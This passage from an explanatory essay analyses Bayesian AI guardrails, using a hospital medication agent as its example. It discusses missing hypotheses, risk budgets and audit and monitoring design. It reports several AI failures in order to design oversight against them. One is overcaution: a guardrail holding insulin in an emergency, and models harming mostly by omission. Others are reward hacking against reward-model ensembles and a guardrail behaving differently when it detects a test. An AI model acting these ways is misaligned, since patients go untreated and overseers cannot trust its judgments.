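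In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues defend realizability by pointing out that their theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* counters that an AI system's hypotheses can't include the exact truth, because the system is part of the world it models and can't contain a hypothesis more complex than itself. The post describes an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can leave parts of the world unspecified, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. Infra-Bayesianism may be the better foundation in the long run, but *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees currently provable for such agents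 "pretty weak".

### Readings that the network misses

Even if the ideal posterior includes the right reading, the trained network may leave it out. Bengio calls a plausible hypothesis that the network leaves out a missing mode, and he considers this the serious danger. Including a wrong hypothesis only makes the guardrail too cautious, and training can often correct it. A missing hypothesis is hard to discover because the network almost never generates it. He suggests ensuring that the AI considers at least every theory people have written down, so that it misses only theories that people have missed too. For the word "harm", these would include philosophers' rival accounts, and the guardrail would then block the overdose that was coming anyway. It would also reject withholding the fitness course.

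Related experiments use several reward models together. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares averaging their scores with using the lowest. Averaging fails if one member wrongly gives a high score that training can exploit. Using the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate, though it can reduce performance. But the members may all make the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles work better when their members differ in pretraining, not only in fine-tuning, but that even then all members share some failures. If a supplier fine-tunes ten copies of one model on the same incident database, all ten may fail to penalize harms the database doesn't record.

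### How much weight is enough

LawZero's assumption of semantic coverage is meant to rule out missing readings of this kind. The 2026 guardrail averages over the posterior, so it depends on the intended reading having enough weight. It compares log-odds, which gives small weights more influence than a fixed 5% limit would.

In the psychiatric record example, suppose that withholding the record leaves a 0.1% risk of harm on both readings. If reading B has a weight of 5%, Δ is about 3.9, so a guardrail with a log-odds threshold of 0.5 blocks the release. If B has a weight of one in 10,000, Δ is 0.09 and the guardrail allows it. The guardrail blocks the release when B's weight is at least about 0.07%. A weight of 0.05% would therefore be too low, but the definition of semantic coverage, which rules out "confidently" excluding the intended reading, doesn't say whether a weight that low counts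 as a confident exclusion.

Auditors can estimate this weight for readings they have thought of by recording the model's probabilities instead of converting them to yes or no. On a case where A and B disagree, a 4.6% probability of harm is wrong if the correct answer is "harm", but the hospital can see from it that the guardrail still gives some weight to privacy.

The safety bound built from C_bad and R_shell doesn't help here, because it measures danger using the posterior's own estimates. Bengio and colleagues have to assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough.

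### Acceptable risks add up

A guardrail can judge every action correctly and still allow too much risk in total. In the bandit game, an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has about a 93% chance of an explosion. In the hospital, 40 orders that each add a 0.5% risk would all pass a 5% limit, but together they could give a patient up to a 20% chance of harm.

This 20% limit is the sum of the risks, and it holds whether or not they are related. *AI Harness* uses the same kind of sum for failures of a system's assumptions, and notes that the sum gives no guarantee over unlimited time if the risk per step stays above zero.

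Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a risk budget for a limited period. The hospital could allow a 2% risk for a patient's whole stay. It could divide this equally among 40 orders, at 0.05% each, or let urgent orders use more. Bengio and colleagues leave the details, including when to reset the budget, to future work. If the budget is badly designed, routine orders could use it up before a patient needs a risky but necessary drug.

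### When blocking does harm

The guardrail's safe option is to withhold an action, but withholding may be unsafe in a hospital. If the agent orders insulin for a patient in a diabetic emergency and the guardrail holds the order until a pharmacist arrives in the morning, the patient could die. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative choice, and say that cases where it carries risk need a separate analysis.

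Omissions cause much of the harm that medical AI can do. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on questions that family doctors put to specialists. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models had higher average scores for harm by omission than by commission. GPT-5.2, one of the two models the researchers ranked as most safety-trained, scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. Claude Opus did the scoring and was also one of the six, so the exact figures deserve some caution. These models gave advice rather than guarding an agent, but a guardrail also creates an omission whenever it blocks an order.

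The hospital's wording makes this worse. H covers harm "because of the action", so a patient who dies waiting for a blocked order doesn't count. The hospital could add a second harm event for patients who come to harm because the guardrail blocked something. With several readings of harm, though, giving the insulin may be harmful under one reading and withholding it harmful under another. The highest estimate of harm may be 90% for both choices, and the cautious rule then gives no reason to prefer either. Refusing everything in the bandit game only ended the game, but the hospital needs a pharmacist on call for when the guardrail refuses.

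### A limited permission

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When Bengio and colleagues announced the 2024 paper, one of them described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" and agreed that the hard part is obtaining the Bayesian system the proofs assume. A passed audit can support one step in such an argument, and the hospital can use the guardrail in a way that makes the argument depend less on the missing steps.

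The hospital might issue this permission: "For six months, this version of the guardrail may release medication orders for adult patients without a pharmacist's check if every drug was on the hospital's list on the day of the audit. A pharmacist reviews all other actions." A pharmacist would then review the 1% of orders that involve new drugs, which removes the 10,000 from the budget but adds 10,000 reviews a day. If only 120 of the probes concerned patients on more than twelve medicines, the hospital could exclude those patients too.

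Monitoring can supply some of the missing numbers. Each week, clinicians could draw 300 past decisions at random and judge them by what the hospital meant to prevent. Because they draw the sample after the guardrail has decided, the guardrail can't react to signs of a test. Ten weeks without an error would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the live error rate for that period, including errors from wording gaps and differences in use. The audit is still worth doing first, because it takes place before any patient is at risk.

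The clinicians can count only the errors they recognise. The hospital could look for unnoticed harm by running blood tests on randomly chosen patients who seem well. This is one of the few checks that could show that a guardrail uses "harm" to mean judged harm, though it will find only damage that the tests can detect.

The permission should also state what ends it. Changing the model, its instructions or the wording of H should trigger a new audit. A new agent should also trigger one, because it may search harder for permitted actions, as should a change in the mix of patients that pushes k above 5. A single fatal misreading should suspend the permission immediately.

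For less serious errors, the hospital needs a rule that allows for chance. If the true error rate is 0.1%, a weekly sample of 300 contains at least one error about a quarter of the time, and two or more about 4% of the time. A rule that calls for a new audit after two errors in one week would cause about two unnecessary audits a year. If the error rate rose to 1%, the same rule would trigger an audit in four weeks out of five. The pharmacists would check the orders themselves until the guardrail passed a new audit on fresh probes.
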